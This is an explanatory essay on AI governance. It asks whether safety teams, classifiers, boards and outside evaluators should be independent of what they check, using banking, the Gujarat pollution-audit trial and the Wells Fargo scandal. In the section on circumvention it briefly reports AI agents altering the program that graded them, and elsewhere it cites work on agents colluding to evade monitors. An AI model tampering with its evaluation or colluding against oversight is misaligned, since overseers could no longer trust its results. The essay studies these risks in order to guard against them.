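# Should the component that enforces AI policy be independent of the one it polices?

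## What enforces AI policy, and what it could be independent of

An AI policy is a rule that restricts what an AI system may do, or what the people who build and sell it may do with it. Governments write some of these rules. Developers write many more, including usage policies for customers, security rules for staff, and frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. To enforce a rule, someone or something has to compare conduct with it and act when the two differ. Banking, aviation and software engineering have long faced the question of whether that enforcer should be independent of the people and systems under the rule, but the question is fairly new for AI developers.

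The policed component is the model, team or business unit whose conduct a policy restricts. The enforcement layer is the software, staff or committee that checks the policed component against the policy and can block, correct or report it. This definition doesn't require the two to be separate. A research team that reviews its own work against a checklist is also an enforcement layer, although it isn't at all independent.

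### One rule, four enforcers

Suppose a developer commits not to release any model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon unless safeguards are in place, such as filtering out dangerous answers and checking the identity of customers who want the filter off. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set risk thresholds and consult them at every go/no-go decision on development or deployment. The commitment in this example is an ordinary threshold of that kind, applied to the decision to release a model.

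Software can enforce part of an AI policy. Once the model is on sale, a classifier (a separate model trained to recognise forbidden content) checks requests and answers and blocks those about weapons. The policed component is the model being sold. The classifier works in a fraction of a second and without fatigue, but it has no bearing on whether the company should have released the model.

A safety team handles that decision, testing whether the model has the dangerous capability and whether the safeguards hold up when people try to break them. The team polices its own colleagues, the researchers and product managers who want to release the model. Its power over them varies a great deal. It has stop authority if it can halt the release without their consent, but not if it can only write a memo.

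A board committee may sit above the safety team and check management as a whole, including whether the tests happened and whether the chief executive waived the rule. Such a committee meets a few times a year and depends heavily on what others tell it. It is also rare, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for an established board risk committee responsible for AI safety.

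Finally, an outside body can check the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promised "employee-like access" to third-party evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, who would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and report incidents (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). The evaluators could not stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues 2026) found no laboratory that had said who outside the company can stop anything.

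The four are not substitutes for one another. A classifier doesn't help if the company ships the model without it, and a board that blocks every dangerous release cannot screen each customer's request. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentions both the safeguards developers put in place and whether those developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The same group can also both enforce a rule and be subject to it. The safety team, for example, enforces the rule against the product team, and the board enforces it against the safety team.

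### Independent of whom, and in what respect

Describing an enforcer as "independent" is incomplete without saying what it is independent of. The description also needs to say in what way, because an enforcer can be independent of the component it polices in one way and wholly dependent on it in another.

In 1993 a committee examining the Space Shuttle's flight software set out three kinds of independence for a team that checks other people's code, in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means that they belong to an organisation outside the one building the software and decide what to test, how and when. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation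 controls their budget. NASA's current software handbook keeps nearly the same list, with "cost" in place of "financial".

The committee also had an example of managerial independence without full financial independence. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme, so the programme could not give it orders. But the programme provided part of the money for the office's checking work, which gave it some influence over the office's budget.

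For AI, the three kinds of independence need dividing a little further, mainly because "technical independence" includes several properties, and an enforcer that is itself software can have some without the others. Five questions cover the resulting kinds.

| Dimension | Question | How an enforcer of the release rule could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who commands the enforcer? | The head of product sets the safety team's tasks and can dismiss its leader |
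| Measurement | Who decides what to measure, and how? | The team that trained the model picks the weapons test and the pass mark |
| Resources | Who pays, and who allots staff, computing power and access? | The safety team borrows computing time from the team whose model it tests |
| Software | Whose code does the check run on? | The filter consists of instructions to the very model it should restrain |
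| Error | Whose mistakes does the enforcer share? | The classifier learned from the same data as the model and misses the same disguised requests |

The last of these is the hardest to see because organisation charts and budgets don't show it. Two teams in different companies, with separate money and separate code, can still share a blind spot. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause defeats two supposedly separate safeguards at once. The National Academies committee worried about a simple version of this. Checkers often have to use the developers' compilers and simulators because building a second set costs too much, and a fault in a shared tool can hide the faults the checkers are looking for. The committee advised testing the shared tools separately.

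Real enforcers are independent in some ways and not in others. An outside evaluator is independent in authority, because it does not take orders from the developer's chief executive, but it may rely on the developer for its fee, its computing power and its access to the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, asks governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have funding and sufficient access. The Decoder reports that under the company's plan evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would keep developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and pay evaluators from a pooled fund run by an independent body. A classifier is roughly the opposite of an outside evaluator. The developer owns it, pays for it and can switch it off, but its code may be quite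 separate from the model's.

Labels are a poor guide to independence. The National Academies committee used "embedded" for a checking team that belongs to the developer and reports to the same level of management as the programmers, and thought this arrangement "can only barely be thought of as independent". Amodei's embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices but for a different employer. The two arrangements differ greatly in who has authority over the checkers, but anyone who eats lunch every day with the people they check is open to some of the same peer pressure.

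### The three lines model

Large companies, especially banks, usually organize their internal enforcement using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, published it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and rewrote it in 2020. The IIA published a further revision on 8 July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. Doug Mims (2026) writes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision keeps the core structure and adds more discussion of accountability and independence.

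The first line consists of the people who provide the product or service. They both take the risks and manage them. Under the release rule, the first line is the research and product teams. They answer to senior management, which answers to the board.

The second line provides expertise on risk, monitors it and challenges how it is managed. It includes compliance departments and chief risk officers, and would include the developer's safety team. It is also part of management. Its leaders may have a direct line to the board, and the law often requires such arrangements for banks, but the 2020 text states that second line roles "are never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities".

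The third line is internal audit. Auditors would check whether the safety team ran its tests, whether the tests were adequate, and whether the release followed the rule, but they would not test the model for weapons knowledge themselves. Internal audit answers to the board, which hires and fires the chief auditor, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets the auditor without management present. External evaluators and regulators are outside all three lines.

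An enforcer's independence depends largely on what "answers to" means. A solid line on an organisation chart leads to the person who can hire, pay, direct and dismiss. A dotted line marks a secondary relationship with someone who receives reports and can ask questions but can't hire, pay or dismiss. If a head of safety has a solid line to the chief product officer and a dotted line to the board's risk committee, the committee will hear about a dangerous model, but the product officer will decide the head of safety's bonus. The IIA reverses this arrangement for chief auditors, whose primary line runs to the board, with a line to senior management for administrative purposes if convenient. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing outside supervisors by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension, and the test works just as well inside a company.

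A developer can adopt the whole Three Lines Model faithfully and still have nobody below the board who can stop a release without management being able to override them. Internal audit protects its independence by making no management decisions, and blocking a release is a management decision. The second line can take part in such decisions, but it belongs to management. Only the board is both independent of management and able to block a release, and it learns most of what it knows from the lines below it.

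There are other reasons to doubt the model. The governance writer Norman Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the 2026 definition of the second line is so broad that it includes finance, information security and perhaps production supervisors, and he asks which board or executive decisions the model would change. The second and third lines are also not always kept separate in practice. In IIA survey results released in March 2026, about 32% of internal audit leaders had at least some second-line involvement, which leaves them poorly placed to audit that part of the work. The model is popular, but there seem to be no good studies of whether it reduces risk. For these reasons, it is best treated as a set of terms for describing who checks whom.

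### Capture, starvation, circumvention and plain error

An enforcement layer can fail in several ways, and the remedies differ.

An enforcement layer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of what it polices. Arthur Andersen, for example, earned millions from the energy company Enron and signed off Enron's misleading accounts.

Starvation means the enforcement layer keeps its mandate but lacks the money, staff, computing power or access to carry it out. For example, a safety team is starved if it must test every new model but has only two engineers and four days to do it.

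Circumvention means that the policed component escapes a working check by changing the measure, obtaining waivers or acting where the check does not apply. Both people and models do this. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 altered the program that graded them.

Independence does not fix incompetence. A safety team may have a secure budget, full access, no reason to please anyone and nobody trying to evade it, and still write a bad weapons test. Making the team more independent could even make the test worse if it moves the testers further from the people who understand the model.

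Incompetence, capture, starvation and circumvention can look identical from outside, since in each case a dangerous model gets out. They are easier to tell apart over many decisions. An incompetent enforcer errs in both directions, blocking harmless releases as well as passing dangerous ones, while a captured enforcer's errors lean towards release. A starved enforcer leaves checks undone. A circumvented one carries out its checks without fault, but on something that no longer matters. These categories can mix. Rosenbacke and colleagues list ways in which a nominally independent supervisor could become ineffective: exceptions to its access grow until they cover the parts that count, the events that trigger its stop authority never occur, or the laboratory decides who works on the team and can end the contract. The first two are forms of circumvention written into the supervisor's terms, while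 the laboratory's control over the contract makes capture more likely.

### Why banks, and how far to trust the comparison

Much of the best evidence on these failures comes from banks, mostly because they have long run separate risk departments and kept extensive records. When something goes badly wrong, legislators and regulators can subpoena the emails and minutes and publish them. The sales scandal at Wells Fargo, for example, left records showing who warned whom and what happened next. AI developers have left far fewer public records of this kind. Outsiders see what the companies publish and whatever emerges from leaks and resignations.

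The comparison is weak in two places, the first of which is measurement. A bank's risks are ultimately financial, and banks and their supervisors share ways of measuring them, such as capital ratios and estimates of how much a trading book could lose in a day. People manipulate these numbers, but they agree on which numbers to use. There are no equally settled measures of a model's ability to help build a weapon or escape human control, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A safety team therefore often has only a judgement to defend, where a bank's risk officer could point to a breached limit. Whoever chooses the test also has a large influence on the result.

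The other weakness is in the law. A bank's own risk department is backed by a public supervisor that can compel the bank to act. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, contrasted this with Amodei's plan in remarks to CNBC, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Examiners inside a large bank can order it to drop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and, at the extreme, close it. The proposed AI evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks that if the company also picks them, controls what they see and may ignore what they find, the result looks much like an internal compliance department. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for the big developers, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but said they can force the company to make an informed decision.

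Bank supervision is an imperfect model too. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who admire it, concede that the Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers and years of concerns about Credit Suisse, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Hill noted that critics regularly accuse supervisors of growing too close to the banks. In August 2026, US regulators narrowed their use of warnings and enforcement actions. They told examiners to prioritise material financial risks over process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recount that American banks at first policed one another by agreement, before statute took over. New York's clearing house inspected its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel those that failed.

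These differences weaken some lessons from banking more than others. Internal enforcers that failed at banks did so despite having agreed measures to cite and the backing of a public supervisor. A similar arrangement at an AI developer would have less support, so the lessons from those failures probably still apply. Lessons from the successes are harder to apply, because some of the credit given to a bank's risk department may belong to the on-site examiner.

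## The argument for separation, premise by premise

The usual argument for separating an enforcement layer from the component it polices is about incentives. It has five premises:

1. The policed party gains from lax enforcement.
2. A policed party that controls its enforcer can reward leniency and punish strictness.
3. Enforcers respond to those rewards and punishments.
4. Separation weakens the policed party's influence over the enforcer.
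5. What separation gains is worth more than what it costs.

If all five premises hold, the enforcer should be separate. The argument is mainly about capture, not incompetence, and it applies more directly to people than to software, since a classifier has no career incentives. But a person decides how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it, and that person may well have such incentives. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that might collude, arguing that the team that tunes the agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion.

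The fifth premise depends on costs that vary widely between enforcers. The other four are more general, and each has a serious objection.

### Who gains from lax enforcement

A factory that dumps untreated wastewater saves the cost of treating it, and a product team that skips a month of safety tests gets to market a month sooner. It seems obvious that both gain if the enforcer does nothing.

But companies also have reasons to want strict enforcers. A developer whose model helps someone build a weapon could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers, and a company that expects to exist in twenty years should care about those risks. Some clients even seem to pay extra for honesty. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites some evidence that pollution auditors known for accuracy could charge more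 in the Indian state of Gujarat, where most of the market was corrupt.

This objection is right about some companies, but reputation usually reduces the gain from lax enforcement without eliminating it. The objection treats a company as one person, when the manager who decides on a launch may have changed jobs by the time anything goes wrong, and collects the bonus either way. Much of the harm from a weapon or a polluted river also falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so even a far-sighted company has too little reason to prevent it. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work best in markets with few auditors, but they add that recent American experience suggests it doesn't keep reports reliable even there without regulatory oversight.

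### Favours, and Tirole's model of them

If the product team would gain from a lenient safety team, why not pay the safety team a fixed salary, forbid bribes, and leave it where it is?

The economist Jean Tirole worked out when this is enough. His model, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) and an earlier working paper (Tirole, 1985), has three parties. A principal wants some work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. The principal can't see how hard the agent works, but the supervisor can see some of this. In one of Tirole's examples, the agent makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor is a production engineer who examines a sample. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. At an AI developer, the principal might be the board, the agent the product team and the supervisor the safety team.

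If the principal can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, paying the engineer a fixed salary solves the problem. The engineer earns the same whatever the report contains, and so has no reason to lie. The principal can then set the worker's pay by the number of faulty parts, as if the principal had examined the sample.

If the worker can do the engineer favours that the principal can't see, the engineer will report every sample as perfect. The worker loses pay for every faulty part in the report, the engineer loses nothing by leaving it out, and the two can share the pay this saves. In this extreme case the principal learns nothing and shouldn't have hired an engineer. Tirole doesn't claim that supervisors are useless in general, because the principal may be able to observe something else related to the true quality, such as the number of parts that customers send back,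 and make the engineer's pay depend on that.

The favours are usually non-monetary, because money leaves evidence. Tirole mentions workers who keep the peace for a foreman who covers for them, and defence contractors who hire civil servants they have dealt with. Even a principal who sees such a favour may be unable to prove anything, since the contractor can always say that the civil servant was very talented. No court will enforce the bargain, so the two sides have to trust each other, which takes time. Tirole therefore expects more collusion in long relationships, and sees the use of outside consultants and mobile civil servants as evidence that organisations try to keep relationships short.

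AI developers can influence their evaluators through more than money. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and outside researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that most third-party audits of algorithms come from organisations that the audited party pays. A safety team inside the company is even easier to influence, because its members' promotions, computing time and friendships may all depend on the people who are waiting for the release.

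The possibility of collusion does harm even when nobody colludes. A principal who expects collusion relies on rigid rules instead of the supervisor's judgement. Under such rules, a foreman may be unable to excuse a worker's absence, even when only the foreman knows that the excuse is good. Tirole therefore thinks that counting observed cases of collusion understates the problem.

### A worked example

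A much simpler model than Tirole's is enough to show what separation changes. Passing inspection is worth G to the agent. The agent can spend some of this on favours for the supervisor, but only a share k of what it spends reaches the supervisor as value. The rest is lost because a job offer or a pleasant working life transfers value less efficiently than cash. Before counting any favours, the supervisor gains w more from honest reporting than from false reporting.

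The agent will spend at most G, so the supervisor can receive at most kG. Collusion pays when

kG > w

With G = 100 and k = 0.3, the favours can be worth up to 30 to the supervisor, so the supervisor stays honest only if w is above 30. A fixed salary on its own gives w = 0, because the supervisor earns it whether or not it is honest, so a salary alone works only if k is also zero.

Separation works by lowering k. If someone other than the agent pays the supervisor, decides on promotions and hands out the next assignment, the agent has fewer favours to give. If k falls to 0.05, the favours are worth at most 5 and a w of 6 is enough, even though the agent is just as eager to pass and the supervisor is no more virtuous.

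The principal can instead raise w without moving anyone, by paying a bonus for accuracy or by rechecking some reports and dismissing supervisors who lied. Suppose a second inspector rechecks one report in five and always detects a false one, and a supervisor caught lying loses L. The expected loss from lying is then 0.2L. To keep the supervisor honest, L has to exceed 150 when k is 0.3, but only 25 when k is 0.05. Separation therefore reduces the penalty needed, and a principal who can't separate the supervisor completely can make up some of the difference with rechecks.

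G matters as well. If passing is worth 2,000 instead of 100, even a k of 0.05 makes the favours worth 100. An arrangement that kept a safety team honest when its company was small may therefore fail once a single model is worth billions. Increasing the fines for failing an inspection also raises G, because the agent has more to lose from an honest report. If the regulator does this without changing k or w, it puts more pressure on its own inspectors.

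### Whether enforcers respond

Most auditors and compliance officers presumably don't think favours would sway them. They have professional standards, and often a licence they could lose. One can accept that favours exist and still believe that professionals mostly ignore them. If they do, it would be simpler to dismiss the dishonest few than to redesign the whole arrangement. In the example, conscience is part of w, and perhaps most people have a lot of it.

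The market for carbon offsets is discouraging on this point. Projects sell credits for emissions they claim to have prevented and hire auditors to confirm the claims. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. In a related study, described in Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), they examined 95 projects that earlier work had found to overstate their benefits significantly. Verra is the largest voluntary registry, and 64% of its approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects.

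That makes it hard to blame the problem on a few bad firms. It is weaker evidence about motives, since a large auditor that approves hundreds of projects could easily approve a bad one by mistake. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025) reports Giles's view that auditors may interpret evidence in their clients' favour without consciously deciding to. If so, good character offers little protection, because auditors don't notice the bias they would need to resist.

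### The Gujarat trial

Much better evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues designed with the state's pollution control board and ran over the audit years 2009 and 2010.

Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid a price the two had agreed. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the board. On paper the safeguards were strong. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, by far the most common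 kind in the trial. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review.

The trial covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system, and the rest got a package of changes that affect the example's k and w in different ways.

| Element | Old system | Reformed system | Mainly changes |
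|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The plant picks its auditor | The researchers assign one at random | k |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees | k, and also w, since auditors have more to lose |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges remeasure a random 20% of readings, unannounced | w |
| Incentive pay, second year only | None | Between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy | w |

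Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges remeasure pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The most striking results were for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking too good.

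Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end false reporting. Auditors at the reformed plants still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, so each firm can be compared with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. This difference cannot be explained by the reforms attracting more honest firms, or by the extra income, since a firm had that income whichever plant it was visiting. The comparison is strong, direct evidence that enforcers respond to incentives.

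The reformed plants also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network involved in the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

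The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished. The board issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over by a factor of ten. Honest reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them. Reports from AI evaluators will probably have less effect if nobody can stop a release in response.

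Duflo and colleagues also roughly estimated that the reforms brought benefits of $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive", and separating a safety team from the researchers it checks has different kinds of drawbacks.

### What the package hides

Every reformed plant got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. The trial therefore can't show what any one of them would have done alone, or whether changing who picks and pays the auditor would have worked without anyone rechecking the readings.

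The sample was too small to test the elements separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work in isolation. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses one, the plant can shop for a lenient auditor. If the board assigns auditors at random but the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements, auditors may keep inventing them. Higher pay without checks on auditors' work wouldn't give them a reason to report accurately.

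The evidence about two of the elements is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check there too. The researchers didn't randomise either comparison, but both suggest that raising w explains part of the improvement. The Gujarat results therefore don't prove that separation is sufficient.

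Gujarat has since tried something closer to separation alone. In 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee across the state. But as of 2019 it had not introduced on-site rechecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that supported the trial. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports whether audits stayed accurate without rechecks. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave the amount and payment of fees to guidelines.

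The missing rechecks matter for AI because they would be hard to copy there. In Gujarat, a second team could take the same reading at the same chimney a week or two later. Tests of a model's dangerous knowledge are much less settled, so it is difficult to tell a lenient report from an honest one and to reward accuracy. If w is hard to raise, enforcement has to rely more on lowering k. This is a better argument for separating AI enforcers than the trial's result alone, but it also means that separation would have to work with less help than it had in Gujarat.

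### Influence that survives separation

Separation may also fail to weaken the policed party's influence. Tirole recommends independent auditors as one remedy for collusion, but points out that a special corps to police the police doesn't solve the problem: "Who will take care of the caretakers?" The agent can try to collude with the new supervisor too. The civil servants who went to work for defence contractors already belonged to a separate organisation. Duflo and colleagues worry that, over more than two years, the colleges doing the back-checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

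A separate enforcer may also depend on the component it polices for information. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who knows what. A board committee that relies on the product team's summary of the tests may have formal authority over the release but little real authority, however separate it is from the team.

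An enforcer can also help the party it polices without writing a false report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a favour in return for not monitoring at all. For example, an outside evaluator who hopes to be invited back might never ask to test the model with its safeguards removed. Everything in the resulting report would be true, so rechecking it would find nothing wrong.

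Two papers propose partial remedies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, public registers of conflicts of interest, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares directly in the company they audit. Because a long waiting period might exclude too many qualified people, it also suggests that recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes rotating the AI agents that oversee other agents, much as Tirole would move supervisors between jobs.

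So the fourth premise is true for some channels of influence but not others. If an enforcer moves to a new employer, the developer no longer controls the enforcer's salary and promotion, but it can still refuse the enforcer access.

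## Independence of authority: the Wells Fargo case

An enforcer has independence of authority when the people it polices can't command it. That depends on who hires, pays and dismisses the enforcer, to whom it may report its findings, and what it may stop.

In a well-documented case, enforcers at the American bank Wells Fargo lacked much of this authority. The bank's retail business, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches and for years set them rising sales goals. Managers called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Staff feared losing their jobs if they missed their goals, and thousands cheated. They opened accounts without customers' consent, moved customers' money without permission, and told customers that products came only as a package. Nobody knows how many accounts were fake, but the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales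 misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016.

The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors. Their law firm interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were partly judging themselves and had an interest in blaming management. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank from 2007 to 2016, declined to give an interview, so her side is mostly missing. But the directors quote many emails from the time and admit some mistakes of their own.

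### The reporting lines

Wells Fargo let its businesses largely run themselves, under the motto "run it like you own it", and each had its own risk and personnel staff. Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's group risk officer, reported directly to Tolstedt. She had only a secondary reporting line to head office, first to the chief operational risk officer and, from autumn 2013, to Michael Loughlin, Wells Fargo's Chief Risk Officer.

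Loughlin could not order a business to change anything. He could raise a problem with a risk committee of senior managers, the chief executive or the board. But he depended on Russ Anderson for much of what he knew about the Community Bank, and the directors write that he could only "cajole and persuade" Tolstedt.

| Officer | Main reporting line | Whom the officer could tell | What the officer could stop |
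|---|---|---|---|
| Group risk officer | Head of the Community Bank | Her boss and the Chief Risk Officer | Not the sales goals, which her boss approved |
| Chief Risk Officer | Chief executive | The management risk committee, the chief executive and the board | Nothing inside a business |
| Chief Auditor | Chair of the board's audit committee | The board | Nothing, though he could give a bad rating |

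Tirole would expect a supervisor in roughly Russ Anderson's position to side with the agent. Witnesses told the Wells Fargo directors that she was "running interference" for Tolstedt and filtering what other risk officers heard. When Michael Bacon, the head of Internal Investigations, reported rising misconduct in 2012, she told him he made it sound "so much worse than it is".

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), later gathered sworn testimony to the same effect. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) on Russ Anderson cites the bank's chief compliance officer, who recalled that information sometimes didn't arrive because Russ Anderson hadn't allowed it. Another colleague said he or she suggested sending mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, and that Russ Anderson answered that "no one goes into the branches, not even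 Audit". A settlement has since replaced that decision, and Russ Anderson denies the OCC's allegations. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she said that Wells Fargo was no worse than other banks, and that 5,300 dismissals came to less than one per branch per year.

It is harder to show that the reporting line caused Russ Anderson's behaviour. Loughlin testified that the other group risk officers, who also reported to the heads of their businesses, brought him problems sooner. The line to Tolstedt seems to have made it possible, but not inevitable, for one business to hide problems from head office. That is still a serious defect, because a bank most needs its enforcers when the head of a business is secretive. This could happen even if nobody wanted the misconduct to continue. The directors think Tolstedt and Russ Anderson probably kept the problem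 to themselves so that they could fix it in their own way.

### A warning from 2012

In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic. She worked for Tolstedt, so she was going outside her chain of command. Loughlin asked the Community Bank to explain itself to the management risk committee on 11 September. He sent questions ahead, including how managers knew that the products they sold were in the customer's interest. Matthew Raphaelson, who was in charge of the sales goals, gave a presentation that Loughlin and most of the committee found very unsatisfactory. It had a lot of jargon and few numbers, and the written version didn't mention unauthorised accounts.

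Eight days later Loughlin spoke at a meeting of Stevens's managers, and two of them told him about heavy sales pressure. He advised them to tell Stevens, and then Tolstedt if Stevens did nothing. Afterwards, Tolstedt phoned Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin and "toe the line". Loughlin told Stevens the instruction was ridiculous, but he had no authority to overrule it.

In October Raphaelson, who was responsible for the goals, in effect told Loughlin, the Chief Risk Officer, that they might cause cheating. He emailed Loughlin a saying of the investor Charlie Munger, that low goals reduce performance and high goals "increase the percentage of cheating". Loughlin replied that revenue targets might work better than targets for the number of products sold, but said he was just thinking out loud. He also invited the Community Bank's head of personnel to talk to the committee about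 staff turnover. Tolstedt objected, and Loughlin postponed the talk until the following June, when the committee heard that turnover among branch and call-centre staff had been about 42% in 2012.

The warning had stalled in the management committee. Loughlin didn't need Tolstedt's permission to take it to the board, but he waited. The risk report the board received in February 2013 listed 17 large risks and four emerging ones, but not sales practices. He changed his mind in October 2013, when he learned of a batch of dismissals in Los Angeles and the *Los Angeles Times* began writing about the branches there. The board first saw sales practices on its list of significant risks in February 2014, 17 months after Raphaelson's presentation.

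Stronger authority would have fixed only part of the problem. If Stevens or Russ Anderson had worked for Loughlin, Tolstedt could not have cut him off from them so easily. But by the end of 2012, Loughlin knew enough to alert the board and had the right to do so. The directors blame a culture of deference to the businesses. In his self-review for 2013, Loughlin wrote that he "should have pushed harder".

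Management assured the board throughout 2014 that the situation was improving, and Loughlin came to agree. In February 2015 the risk report to the board downgraded sales practices from high risk to medium. Three months later the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank.

### 230 dismissals, or 2,522

The board's Risk Committee met on 19 May 2015 to discuss the lawsuit. It had asked how many people in total the Community Bank had dismissed over sales practices. Internal Investigations, a unit outside the Community Bank, had figures of 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. A draft of the presentation gave the total as about 1% of retail staff in those years.

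Participants in a conference call before the meeting deleted the 1% figure. All those interviewed later said they couldn't remember why. Based on the emails, the Wells Fargo directors think Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, most likely argued that the figure was unreliable, although the head of Internal Investigations had defended it.

The committee heard instead that 230 employees had lost their jobs. That number was accurate, but it came from a single investigation that had started in Southern California and was less than a tenth of the two-year total. Directors left the meeting thinking the problem was fairly small and mostly local. The board's audit committee received accurate figures for 2014 and 2015 in May 2016. The full board learned of the 5,300 in September 2016, when the bank settled with the City Attorney and two federal regulators.

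Several senior people outside the Community Bank had long known the approximate scale. John Stumpf, the chief executive, had heard by late 2013 that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year, and was pleased that the other 99% were behaving. Loughlin heard a similar number in April 2014, but he was on holiday when his colleagues prepared the May 2015 presentation. The Risk Committee had asked the right question, but it depended on management for the answer, so it had formal authority without much real authority. A board committee at an AI developer such as OpenAI could have the same problem.

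Being outside the bank may not have helped either. According to the OCC, when its examiners asked about dismissals in 2015, Russ Anderson mentioned 30 and later another 160. A year earlier, she had told the management risk committee that there were between 1,000 and 2,000 a year.

### Managing risk where it arises

Wells Fargo's managers argued that a bank takes its risks in its businesses, so the people there understand those risks best and should manage them. Stumpf also thought that people close to the customer made better decisions. Management believed this approach had helped the bank come through the 2008 financial crisis relatively unscathed. The consultancy McKinsey reviewed the risk function in 2013 and proposed many changes, but did not recommend centralising it.

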